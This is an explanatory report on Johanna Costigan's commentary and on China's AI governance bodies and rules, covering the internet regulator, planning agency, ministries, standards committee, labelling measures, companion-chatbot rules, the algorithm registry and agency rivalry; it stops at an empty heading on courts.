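# Johanna Costigan on China's AI Governance Institutions and Regulators

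## Who is Johanna Costigan, and which Chinese bodies govern AI?

Johanna M. Costigan is a writer and editor who covers Chinese technology policy. She is Editor-at-Large at DigiChina, a Stanford University project that has published translations and analysis of Chinese technology policy since 2017, and she writes The Long Game, a newsletter on science, technology and history in China. Much of her recent work is about the Chinese government's rules for artificial intelligence (AI). China has no single AI regulator and, as of mid-2026, no general AI law. An internet regulator, several ministries, an economic planning agency, a standards committee, the legislature and the courts each handle part of AI governance.

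### Costigan's career and writing

Costigan worked on language and history before AI policy. She studied East Asian Studies and Written Arts at Bard College, then spent two years at NYU Shanghai. According to an early biography at New America, she worked on a poetry translation project there and researched China's memorials to its war with Japan. She wrote her master's dissertation, in Contemporary Chinese Studies at Oxford, on how Chinese social media users discuss their country's role in the Second World War. She speaks and reads Mandarin.

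Most of her jobs since then have been editorial. She was a Junior Fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute's Center for China Analysis, according to ChinaFile. She also held editing or research roles at the United Nations and at Trivium China, a firm that tracks Chinese policy. She was DigiChina's Managing Editor before taking her present title. At MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's now-closed think tank, she was Senior Editor and worked with analysts on politics, the economy, technology and energy. She later became Associate Director of Research at the Paulson Institute, where her work covered biodiversity, green finance and conservation, so her AI commentary from that period was probably separate from her main job. Her articles have appeared in WIRED, MIT Technology Review, Foreign Policy, Rest of World, Nikkei Asia and Forbes, among others.

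Costigan's writing on AI governance is mostly short commentary, some of it published very quickly. On 27 December 2025, the day draft rules for "anthropomorphic" AI services such as companion chatbots came out, she published an essay on them in the newsletter *The Long Game*. Other issues cover AI-generated "slop" and the Hangzhou courts. She has also contributed to DigiChina's forums, where specialists each write a few paragraphs on a new document or speech.

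Costigan's usual method is close reading. At Politburo study sessions, an invited expert lectures China's top leaders and Xi Jinping gives a speech. Writing about a 2025 session in DigiChina's *Forum*, Costigan picked out the phrase "paradigm shift" from Xi's remarks and looked for it in the state press. One article in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, used it to describe a change in the limits of human wisdom, the upgrading of traditional industries, and changes in AI systems themselves. She also found it in a discussion of administrative law. From this she concluded that Chinese policymakers "appear tacitly supportive" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, provided it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms.

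Helen Toner of Georgetown University, writing in the same forum, pointed out that the official summary of the session did not mention AGI, large language models or even generative AI. Costigan drew on the newspaper as well as the summary, so the two observations don't contradict each other. But tracing a phrase through state media gives good evidence of which vocabulary officials have adopted, and weaker evidence of what they would permit.

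Costigan is also skeptical of official language. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, she quoted promises of diversity and cooperation from two new government documents, then doubted that Beijing would extend them to Taiwan, which is building its own language model to depend less on Chinese ones. One document came from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central economic planning agency, and the other from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. She did not discuss how the two agencies divide their work. None of her writing is a full study of the bureaucracy, so an account of its structure has to come from other writers.

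### The bodies that govern AI

The policy analyst Matt Sheehan drew such a map in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* in 2026, after Washington and Beijing announced a government dialogue on AI. To identify the right Chinese counterparts for American officials, he sorted the agencies by what each could usefully discuss. He warned that turf wars inside the system are very hard to see from outside and that parts of the guide are informed speculation. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a lawyers' guide, is a useful check on Sheehan's because it covers only formal powers.

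Sheehan's chart has the Party's leaders and commissions at the top, alongside the State Council, China's cabinet. They set direction and give approval. The State Council also issued the two big development plans, the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the "AI+" initiative of 2025, which is meant to spread AI through the economy. But the tier below, which includes the ministries, the CAC and the NDRC, issues nearly all the regulations. Some bodies in the chart belong to the state, some to the Party and some to both, but Sheehan says the Party holds the real political power, working through direct reporting lines and Party committees inside state organisations.

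Among the Chinese bodies that govern AI, the CAC matters most to a company offering an AI service to the public. It has led the writing and enforcement of China's binding AI rules. It also administers security assessments and runs the algorithm registry, the public record of algorithms and AI services that companies must file. McLellan, Leung and Qu (2024) describe two filing tracks, one for certain kinds of algorithm and another for generative AI models. The CAC also serves as the office of a Party commission whose chair, Cai Qi, is Xi's chief of staff, which Sheehan believes gives it fairly direct access to real power. For most of the past five years, it focused mainly on political content. Over roughly the last two, Sheehan writes, the CAC and its subordinate bodies have also turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry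 out tasks with little supervision.

TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, does much of the detailed work by writing technical standards, including those for generative AI. Sheehan counts it among the CAC's subordinates. It has no role in punishing violators. In September 2025 it released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of risks that includes loss of human control over AI. Sheehan says this catalogue is now the roadmap for batches of new standards.

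The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes AI in manufacturing, telecommunications and other industries. It co-signs the CAC's AI regulations, and its subordinate institutes set industry standards and carry out testing and certification. MIIT also led work on the final rules for ethics reviews of AI research and development. According to The Legal 500, the rules took effect in March 2026.

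The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) had pushed for those reviews. According to Sheehan, it was probably the lead author of the 2017 plan, and it was certainly in charge of carrying it out. Since a reorganisation in 2023, it has concentrated on advising the leadership on science strategy and funding major national projects, and its role in domestic AI regulation is now largely indirect.

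The NDRC's role is less clear. The Legal 500 mentions it only briefly, as a supporter of AI infrastructure, and describes the CAC as the central coordinator. Sheehan calls the NDRC "The Coordinator". He says the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 alarmed China's leaders about the gap with the United States, and they gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries without announcing it. He has heard that one of its vice-chairs leads a working group on AI policy, but cannot confirm this. Some public evidence supports his account. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has appeared as the second signatory on key regulations, and it leads the implementation of AI+. The Legal 500 may be describing the coordination of regulation, while Sheehan may be describing the coordination of policy as a whole, including industrial promotion. Sheehan himself is unsure how well the NDRC does the job.

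The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, handles AI-enabled fraud, deepfake offences, cybercrime and the spread of illegal AI-generated content. It often works with the CAC on enforcement against online platforms, and it co-signs some of the CAC's rules. Other regulators oversee AI within their existing areas. For instance, the market regulator handles unfair competition and misleading claims about AI products, and the health authorities handle medical AI.

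China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), passes statutes, which outrank any agency rule. It has legislated sparingly on AI. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article requiring the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. The article gives agencies a statutory basis for more specific rules but contains no detailed duties for companies.

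Courts settle questions that the agencies' rules leave open by applying existing law to disputes about AI. The Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image because the user had made enough creative choices, while courts in Suzhou and Shanghai denied copyright where they found too little human contribution. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that an AI platform can share liability for copyright infringement if it profits from the infringement and fails to take reasonable precautions. Courts also issue general guidance. In August 2025, as MLex reported, the same Hangzhou court published opinions on intellectual property in AI, in line with the city's ambition to become a national AI hub.

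### Laws, measures, standards and campaigns

A law in the strict sense is one passed by the NPC or its Standing Committee. The three that matter most for AI are the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, although none is mainly about AI.

Agency rules, which have names such as "provisions" and "measures", rank below laws. An agency may issue them alone or jointly with others. Companies have to obey "interim measures" like any other agency rule, even though the name sounds tentative.

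Standards supply the technical detail. Mandatory national standards (marked GB) are binding in the areas they cover. Recommended ones (GB/T) are not legally enforceable, but ignoring them carries some risk because regulators often refer to them when judging whether a company has complied with the law. The Legal 500 counts 27 national standards related to AI that China issued in 2025.

A campaign is a period of intense enforcement, not a legal text. An agency announces a set of problems and cracks down on them for a while.

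The rules on labelling AI-generated content use most of this machinery. The CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator jointly issued measures that took effect on 1 September 2025. They require AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry a label that users can see and an identifier hidden in the file's metadata. A mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies how to do this. In a February 2026 article summarised by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Yu Yonghe, who heads a technology bureau at the CAC, described the measures, the standard and a set of practical guidelines as parts of one framework. In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications, and its targets included missing labels.

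OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* explains that binding rules need campaigns behind them because the written rules cannot yet provide enough of a deterrent on their own. It says regulators watch whether non-compliance stays within a tolerable range rather than policing full compliance. Companies, however, may not know how far a campaign will reach. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* (2023) recounts a speech to the NPC in which the economist Huang Yiping urged the leadership to give up "campaign-style rectification" of technology companies and tell them more precisely what to avoid. Huang worried that officials could interpret vague slogans too broadly when putting a policy into practice.

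### Many specific rules, no general law

Since 2022 China has introduced separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and other synthetic media, generative AI services, content labels, ethics reviews and, from July 2026, anthropomorphic AI services. Lawyers call this the "small-incision" approach. An agency picks one technology or use that is causing trouble and writes a rule for it, relying on existing data and cybersecurity laws for everything else. This is much faster than passing a comprehensive statute through a legislature, and a narrow rule is easier to replace when the technology changes.

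Regulators also learn from this approach. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) argued that each targeted rule added to the bureaucracy's know-how and left behind tools it could reuse. For example, officials set up the algorithm registry under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, then used it again under the 2023 rules on generative AI for services subject to the same filing requirement. They still added a second filing specifically for generative AI models. Carnegie expected this experience to help China draft a national AI law in the years ahead.

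China has not yet passed that law. The State Council said in 2023 that it would work towards one, and scholars have written drafts, which have no legal force. The NPC put AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026, but there was no official draft by mid-2026, according to The Legal 500. Slow progress is not unusual. DigiChina's *Forum* on one of the scholars' drafts recounts that work on a personal information law began in the early 2000s and stalled for years, and that the statute only took effect in 2021. Each new targeted rule also makes a general AI law less urgent. If agencies can already require filing, testing and labels, a general law would mostly add common definitions and a clearer division of authority, which agencies tend to fight over.

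In his speech at the July 2026 conference, Xi called for new AI laws and regulations. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China wrote in the DigiChina forum on the event that the most likely immediate results were more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies can release. Agencies could impose both without waiting for the legislature.

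## How does China's internet regulator write and enforce AI rules?

The CAC can turn a draft into binding rules within months because it does not need a legislative vote. It published draft measures on anthropomorphic AI services on 27 December 2025 and closed the consultation on 25 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration closes consultation on draft Interim Measures* (2026). It issued the final text with four other agencies on 10 April, and the measures took effect in July. The rules on labelling AI-generated content took nearly twice as long. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) dates the first draft to September 2024 and the final text to March 2025, after which companies had until September to prepare.

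### The measures on AI companions

Chinese officials and experts were discussing the harms of companion chatbots before the CAC released its draft. Singer and Sheehan (2026) report in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that people in Chinese policy circles often cited the case of a Florida mother who sued Google and the chatbot company Character.ai after her teenage son's suicide. In September 2025, three months before the CAC's draft, TC260 listed addiction to anthropomorphic AI products in version 2.0 of its risk catalogue.

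The draft covered products that "simulate human personality traits, modes of thinking, and communication styles" and interact emotionally with people. It applied only to services for the public in mainland China. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explained that this excluded companies' internal tools and products for overseas users.

China's draft rules on human-like AI would require providers to tell users at log-in that they are dealing with an AI, and to remind them every two hours or when signs of overdependence appear, according to Insurance Journal's *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems* (2025). Providers would also have to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, as far as privacy allows, and intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. This is awkward because a company can only judge dependence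 by closely monitoring intimate conversations. Services offering "emotional companionship", which the draft does not define, would have to let users leave as soon as they ask.

The strictest duties concerned self-harm. Providers had to prepare responses to comfort users in distress and point them to professional help. If a user clearly brought up self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation. Singer and Sheehan cite legal scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. Human takeover would also be expensive, because a company with millions of users would need trained staff available at all hours.

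Providers with at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users would also have to undergo a security assessment, according to Techdatorom (2025). The threshold of 100,000 monthly users is low for a consumer app in China, so the requirement would apply well beyond the biggest companies.

The provision on training data would probably have burdened the industry most. Existing standards let companies train on a user's conversations unless the user opts out, but the draft would require each user to opt in. Singer and Sheehan note that nearly all of these companies train their models on user interactions, and they expected the CAC to soften or drop the provision.

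Costigan's essay on the draft measures, "Use Generative AI; Don't Let It (Ab)use You", presented them as a response to "addiction" to "human-like" products. That was a fair description of their most novel part. China had long regulated young people's use of games and the internet, but its 2023 rules on generative AI had only a vague, unenforced line about addiction. Singer and Sheehan emphasize suicide and the technical burden on companies more than Costigan's title does.

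### Who the final text covers

The draft's definition was broad enough to cover almost any chatbot. Most general-purpose chatbots imitate human conversation, and most will respond emotionally if a user prompts them to. Singer and Sheehan also noticed that the draft set extra duties for "emotional companionship services", which would make little sense if it covered only companion apps. Still, they doubted that the CAC wanted to put such heavy requirements on every chatbot in China, because it had spent three years streamlining compliance to avoid holding back Chinese AI companies.

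One way out was to regulate a type of behaviour instead of a type of product. While the CAC was revising the draft, TC260 called for submissions on an accompanying standard, which could define "emotional interaction". Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and TC260 member, proposed a test with three criteria:

- The system has an emotion-recognition function that is switched on.
- What it recognises affects its answers.
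- It responds in a structured, empathetic style.

A dialogue that met any two of the criteria would fall under the rules. A chatbot that was exempt while fixing a spreadsheet could therefore become subject to them when the user started talking about a divorce. This approach is more precise than a list of products, but a company would have to monitor every conversation to know which rules applied.

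The final measures support Costigan's focus on human-like services as a separate regulatory target, but they cover much more than addiction. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reported that the measures make providers responsible for security throughout a service's life, from deployment through upgrades to termination. The measures also bar providers from giving users' interaction data to third parties. This ban is separate from the opt-in rule for training, because a company can train its own model on conversations without sharing them.

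The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) may be applying the new category of anthropomorphic interactive services narrowly. Of the 133 generative AI services that completed filing in September and October 2026, after the measures had taken effect, the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) identifies one as an anthropomorphic interactive service. The number would presumably be much higher if officials were treating every conversational model as anthropomorphic. The evidence is thin, though, because the notice covers only two months and companion apps already on the market may have filed earlier as ordinary generative AI services.

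On 3 April, a week before it issued these measures, the CAC published draft rules on digital virtual humans. CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) links the draft to a different problem, the unauthorised use of people's names and images.

### Protecting minors

In "Which Internet Keeps Kids Safer?" (February 2026), Costigan observed that social media companies' responsibility for minors was finally getting attention, thirteen years after Facebook went public. The title suggests a comparison between China's internet and other countries'.

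China had many rules for minors before it had any on AI companions. It limits how long they can play video games and bans phones during school. Mobile internet providers must offer a "minor mode" that parents can turn on. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms also require a minors' mode that limits content and time, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun.

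The draft rules on anthropomorphic AI extended this approach to chatbots. Minors would have to give a guardian's contact details when registering, and the provider would have to contact the guardian promptly if the child clearly brought up self-harm. Minors would need a guardian's permission to use emotional companionship services, and the guardian could then restrict some uses and receive summaries of the child's chats. A provider that suspected a user was a minor would have to switch to minor mode automatically and offer a way to appeal. Elderly users would also need an emergency contact, and chatbots could not imitate their relatives.

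Singer and Sheehan compare the draft with a California law signed in October 2025. Both require chatbots to refer users at risk of self-harm to suicide prevention resources and to remind users to take a break, after three hours in California and two in China. They differ mainly in enforcement. California lets users sue for damages, which leaves companies freer to choose their own safeguards, while China prescribes the safeguards and relies on the CAC to check them.

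China's approach is stricter on paper, but it is unclear which model keeps children safer because, as Singer and Sheehan point out, neither has a track record at scale. The Chinese model also depends on companies guessing correctly who is a child. If they guess badly, some children will get the adult version and some adults will have to prove their age. Platforms already face a similar problem detecting AI-generated content, where the results are easier to see.

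### Labels and clean-up campaigns

"Slop" is a dismissive word for low-quality AI-generated content produced in bulk. In "Will Beijing Win its War Against AI Slop?", Costigan wrote that Chinese regulators had spent years trying to control AI-generated material, which she described as "by nature in tension with a controlled cyberspace". She also discussed implementation, where the labelling rules have had most of their problems.

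The current labelling rules grew out of earlier ones. From 2020, audio and video services had to label synthetic material prominently, although regulators had not specified what "prominent" meant. The 2022 rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media introduced the two kinds of label in use today, visible and hidden. The Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL) explains that under the 2025 measures, AI-generated content needs a visible label only if it might confuse the public. The file's metadata must always contain a hidden identifier. Users can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must first set out the user's responsibilities in an agreement, and then keep records for at least six months.

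The accompanying standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies details such as the size of visible watermarks and how to embed metadata in different file formats. TC260 and the market regulator finalised it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The CAC released it with the final measures on 14 March 2025, as Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) reported. Releasing them together was an improvement on 2023, when the generative AI rules told companies to uphold "core socialist values" and companies then waited months for a testing procedure.

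Yu Yonghe, the CAC bureau head, described the design choices in the article that Geopolitechs translated. Large platforms tested the system before its launch. The drafters chose metadata over digital watermarks embedded in the content. Watermarks would have been harder to remove, but many small and medium-sized platforms lacked the skills to use them. The drafters also required the metadata to record only the last platform that distributed a file, because storing the whole chain would have cost more. Text can carry a small "AI" mark in the corner, and audio can carry the letters "AI" in Morse code.

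Yu also says that platforms have no mandatory duty to detect AI-generated content, while OCPL says they must actively detect it. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because platforms must look for metadata and other traces of AI generation and add a label when they find them, but no binding standard sets how accurate their detection must be.

Yu reports official figures showing that in the first four months, services such as Doubao and DeepSeek labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, while Douyin, Weibo and other distribution platforms added notices to more than 220 million. When TC260's secretariat surveyed internet users a month after the rules took effect, about 76% had clearly noticed more labels and 60% thought the labels worked as a warning. These figures don't measure how much unlabelled content still circulates, which matters more for misinformation.

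OCPL found plenty of unlabelled AI content. A screenshot, a change of file format or an upload to another platform can strip out the metadata. Detection software then has to rely on the content itself, and it often fails when only part of a real image has been altered. OCPL cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully AI-generated images and 55% on partly edited ones. Sellers on Taobao, a shopping site, offer to remove visible watermarks. Platforms have also wrongly flagged so much human work as AI-generated that some digital artists livestream themselves drawing to prove they made it.

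Companies also have different commercial incentives to label and police AI content. Dreamina, an image and video generator owned by ByteDance, watermarks output for free users but not for paying customers. Rednote, a social platform, depends on a sense of personal connection, so it has more reason to police AI content than a platform that earns its money from traffic. It has gone further than the rules require, and between January and April 2026 it dealt with more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct, including over 800,000 accounts run by AI.

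The CAC fills some of the gap with clean-up campaigns called Qinglang, or "clear and bright". In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against AI misuse. The second phase targeted misinformation at a time when fake news was spreading after natural disasters, Wilkins writes in *China Is Cracking Down on AI Slop*. In February 2026 regulators moved against false information that carried no AI label, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. Costigan illustrated her essay that month with a news broadcast about a crackdown of this kind. In April 2026 the CAC began a broader campaign with the Ministry of Public Security and other agencies against fraud, deepfakes, illegal applications and disinformation, as The Next Web reported in *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation*.

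These campaigns are small relative to the volume of content. The CAC says one campaign cleared 960,000 problematic items in two months, while Chinese internet users upload more than 130 million videos a day. In early June 2026, during the latest campaign, OCPL's researcher still found many unlabeled videos on WeChat and Rednote that were obviously AI-generated.

Officials also have mixed aims, which complicates the conflict Costigan describes. Beijing wants less deceptive AI content, but it also wants a large AI content industry, which uses the same tools. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* describes how state media praise AI video as a source of growth and how the government produces AI slop itself.

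### Filing in the algorithm registry

The algorithm registry lets the CAC check a service before it reaches the public, while labels and campaigns deal with content that already exists. Costigan has written little about how the registry works, so the details here come from the CAC, lawyers and other researchers.

Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file with the CAC, and officials can interpret that category broadly. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a generative AI product needs an algorithm filing with the central CAC and a generative AI filing with the provincial CAC. A product with no generative function needs only the algorithm filing.

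The security assessment for generative AI draws on the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services*, which TC260 issued in February 2024. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the document mainly covers training data security, model security and the provider's safety measures. It gave companies the procedure missing from the 2023 rules, including how to test training data and model outputs for illegal content.

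If a company builds an app on someone else's model and that model has already completed filing, the company follows a lighter process and registers with its local CAC office instead. Once the app is live, it must show the model's name and filing or registration number prominently or on the product's details page.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications had registered through the lighter route, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025. There were therefore 497 new filings and 520 new registrations in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 and 330 in all of 2025. More companies now seem to be building on existing models than filing new ones.

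Other counts of the registry are much higher because they cover more of it. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 records up to November 2025 from several sets of filings. Qian, who also wrote OCPL's study of labelling, argues that the records show crowded, uncoordinated competition among companies rather than the centrally planned race to AGI that many outsiders imagine.

Specialists disagree about whether this amounts to a licensing system. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts the views of the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang and Matt Sheehan. Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many AI firms now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence. Sheehan reached essentially the opposite conclusion. Zhang's description fits the lighter route well. A full filing looks more like a request for permission,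 since the company has to complete it before launch and the wait can be long. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Beijing officials presented an average filing time of two months as an achievement, which they attributed to one-on-one guidance for companies.

Where a company files may also affect how hard the process is. Beijing had completed filings for 216 large models by then, more than anywhere else in China, so its officials had the most practice. OCPL found that provincial offices differ in how rigorously they assess services, even though a successful filing lets a company offer its service nationwide.

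## Do China's ministries, regulators and courts compete over AI?

Chinese agencies probably compete over AI, but outsiders rarely see it happen. They infer it from who signs a rule, in what order, and which agency gains responsibilities in a reorganisation. The same evidence often fits a simpler explanation, that each agency handles the part of AI it knows best. Costigan documents the agencies' different mandates but not rivalry between them, so the case for rivalry comes from other writers.

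### The case for competition

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) described China's ministries as "fractious and highly competitive", each trying to get the levels above it to adopt its policies. MOST succeeded with research ethics. It published a draft in July 2021, and the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a version under their own names in March 2022. The CAC repeatedly took its concerns about algorithms to the Central Committee and wrote the rules once the Committee had approved the topic. MOST did not sign the rules on recommendation algorithms or deepfakes.

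Sheehan thought the CAC's lead might not last. Its core job is controlling online content, which made it the obvious choice to write rules on news feeds and fake videos. It had a weaker claim to lead on self-driving cars, financial technology or frontier research. He expected MIIT to gain influence as regulation moved towards industry. He also thought MOST might regain influence, partly because of a recent government restructuring and partly because the draft rules on generative AI covered how companies train models.

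That restructuring began in March 2023. The reform plan created a Party commission for science and technology and made MOST the commission's office, which brought the ministry closer to the leadership. But the plan also moved some of MOST's work to other ministries, with high-tech industry planning going to MIIT. A new National Data Administration under the NDRC took over some digital planning from the CAC.

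The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) did not recover its influence over AI rules. Even ethics reviews, which had been its own project, moved to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). This is the clearest sign of responsibility passing from one agency to another, although it doesn't show that MOST resisted.

The CAC has done better than Sheehan expected. Regulation did move beyond censorship, and in June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment listed labelling, psychological harm to users and AI-related job losses among the government's newer concerns. But the CAC took the lead on the rules for labels and companion chatbots. Sheehan's forecast has been more accurate for research than for consumer products.

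### The case for a division of labour

On the other view, the CAC controls services, MIIT supplies technical support and the NDRC plans. The CAC's rule-writing fits this view quite well. According to Sheehan, the CAC often borrows experts from think tanks tied to MIIT or MOST. One of them, MIIT's China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, has worked closely with the CAC on AI governance. When a draft becomes final, the CAC brings in other agencies as co-signatories, which gives them a stake in the rule and helps with enforcement.

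Which bodies sign a rule also tends to depend on its subject. The market regulator signed the rules on recommendation algorithms, which deal with unfair competition and price discrimination, but not the rules on deepfakes. The police ministry signed both. Nine bodies signed general guidance on algorithms in 2021, and five signed the 2026 measures on anthropomorphic AI.

Driverless cars are another example of agencies working together. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, wrote in DigiChina's March 2026 forum on the 15th Five-Year Plan that existing law would have kept the technology in the lab. Regulators therefore opened test zones, approved pilots and gradually built rules on liability and insurance. Robotaxis have spread to more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six US cities that have commercial services. Zhang credits a hierarchical system that can coordinate legislation, approvals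 and local experiments once a sector is judged strategic. If so, agencies may cooperate less on subjects that the leadership cares less about.

Joint signatures can also be evidence of competition. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) explain that officials pay attention to the order of names on a major regulation and to which ministry coordinates its implementation, because budgets and promotions depend on both. Singer and Sheehan therefore saw the NDRC's second place among the signatories of the 2023 generative AI measures, ahead of five other agencies, as a challenge to the CAC's dominance.

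They also describe a new procedure for checking whether proposed regulations would hurt the economy, especially business confidence. This could give the NDRC grounds to object to another agency's draft, but they give no example of the NDRC stopping a rule this way. The CAC still signed first and kept control of content policy.

### Swings between control and growth

Singer and Sheehan offer a broader explanation, that which agency is in charge depends on how confident China's leaders are in the country's technology. The leaders favour growth and loosen the rules when they think China is behind, and tighten control when they feel confident.

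| Period | How things looked to China's leaders | Lead agency | Main policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind in AI, steady economic growth | MOST | The 2017 AI development plan |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Confident in AI, economy rebounding in 2021 | CAC | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT, weak economy | CAC and NDRC | Interim measures on generative AI |
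| From early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek, weak economy | Unclear as of July 2025 | Measures on labelling AI content |

On this account, an agency can lobby for a bigger role, but it succeeds only if the leadership wants what it offers. The generative AI rules are an example. In April 2023 the CAC, acting alone, published a draft that required training data to be true and accurate, which no developer of a large language model could guarantee. In June, youth unemployment reached 21.3%. The final text in July was much softer and had the NDRC's name on it. Scholars and companies had also pushed for changes, so the NDRC was not solely responsible for the softer text.

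The CAC may also have had its own reasons to soften the rules. Singer and Sheehan point out that a chatbot gives each answer to one person, while a social media post can reach millions. A chatbot that occasionally says the wrong thing about Taiwan is therefore a smaller threat to the Party than a viral post. If the CAC came to share this view, the softer rules weren't necessarily a defeat for the agency.

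Singer and Sheehan acknowledge that the theory gives less guidance after 2025. DeepSeek restored the leadership's confidence in Chinese AI, which gave it reason to tighten control. But the economy stayed weak, and venture capital investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of that year, which was a reason to put growth first.

Beijing has since pursued both growth and control. The NDRC leads AI+, while the CAC has added rules on labels and companion chatbots. This looks more like two agencies doing different jobs than like policy swinging between two goals. The Carnegie Endowment also notes that China largely caught up with the United States in AI during four years of the world's most burdensome AI regulation. Carnegie doesn't say that the rules caused this, but control and growth seem to conflict less than the pendulum theory implies.

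### Two offers to developing countries

Costigan compares the NDRC, China's planning agency, and the CAC, its internet regulator, most directly in DigiChina's forum on the July 2026 World AI Conference. Both agencies had issued documents for a foreign audience. In its AI Development Cooperation Action Plan, the NDRC promises to contribute "global public scientific goods to the Global South". The CAC's initiative on the global governance of AI agents includes a section on respecting different countries' models of governance.

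These offers match what each agency does at home. Costigan presents them as parts of one campaign to win over countries outside the West, along with Xi's promise in his keynote that AI should not erode other nations' cultures. She doesn't mention any competition among the agencies to lead the campaign.

She takes the campaign's appeal seriously because most countries have no frontier AI lab and reasonably worry about being shut out of an economy built on AI. Its language is meant for them, not for policymakers in Washington, who may dismiss it. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China similarly thought the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai might attract countries that cannot afford the best American models and don't want to follow rules written without them. Schaefer wanted to see a broader range of members before calling it a success.

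Costigan doubts the promises because China's claim to be a developing country is harder to believe as its economic power grows, and because she sees nothing in the documents to suggest that Beijing would put diversity and equality ahead of its political preferences.

Costigan's example is Taiwan's own language model, which draws on Taiwanese government data, ethnic minority languages and the traditional Chinese characters that mainland China has replaced with simplified ones. The documents praise this kind of cultural independence, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's model.

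The example shows that the promises have a limit, but Taiwan is an extreme case because Beijing claims it as part of China. Beijing might have no objection to a similar model in Kenya or Indonesia. A more ordinary problem for those countries is dependence on Chinese technology. Schaefer argues that the popularity of China's open-source models gives Beijing a chance to create such dependence, and this could happen without any political dispute.

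### Five-year plans

In November 2025 Costigan published the essay "China Is Beating Trump In The Race To Deploy Real-World AI". Its subtitle contrasts America's "one busy CEO" with China's five-year plan. She explained her view of planning in more detail in DigiChina's March 2026 forum, which she co-edited.

Costigan argues that Chinese officials give companies cues through plans and slogans such as AI+ and "technological self-reliance". The practical instructions are to upgrade existing industries, find more business uses for AI, use scarce computing power efficiently and obey the regulations. In the United States, by contrast, the heads of AI labs set the terms of the debate with predictions about AGI.

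Costigan compares two documents to work out how urgent AGI is for Beijing. The five-year plan, which runs to 2030, encourages researchers to explore "development pathways" towards AGI, but the government's 2026 work report doesn't mention it. She concludes that officials regard AGI as a worthwhile long-term goal but want companies to get economic value from other kinds of AI in the meantime.

The comparison is useful because the two documents cover different periods. Her point about translation is weaker. She says the plan's Chinese term means "general-purpose" AI, which suggests a versatile tool more than a humanlike mind. But Chinese writers also use the term for AGI, and Paul Triolo of the Asia Society translated it that way in the same forum.

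China's planning also uses financial incentives. Charles Sun of Yale described in the forum how subsidies and government purchasing make it cheaper for companies to follow the state's priorities. Some data centres using Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half. The cues Costigan describes would probably have less effect without these incentives.

Costigan says little about competition between agencies in her account of planning. She writes about "Beijing", "officials" and "state planners", and doesn't ask which ministry wrote which part of the plan. This works for explaining what the state wants from companies, but it would hide any disagreement that came before the final text.

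### How courts make AI policy

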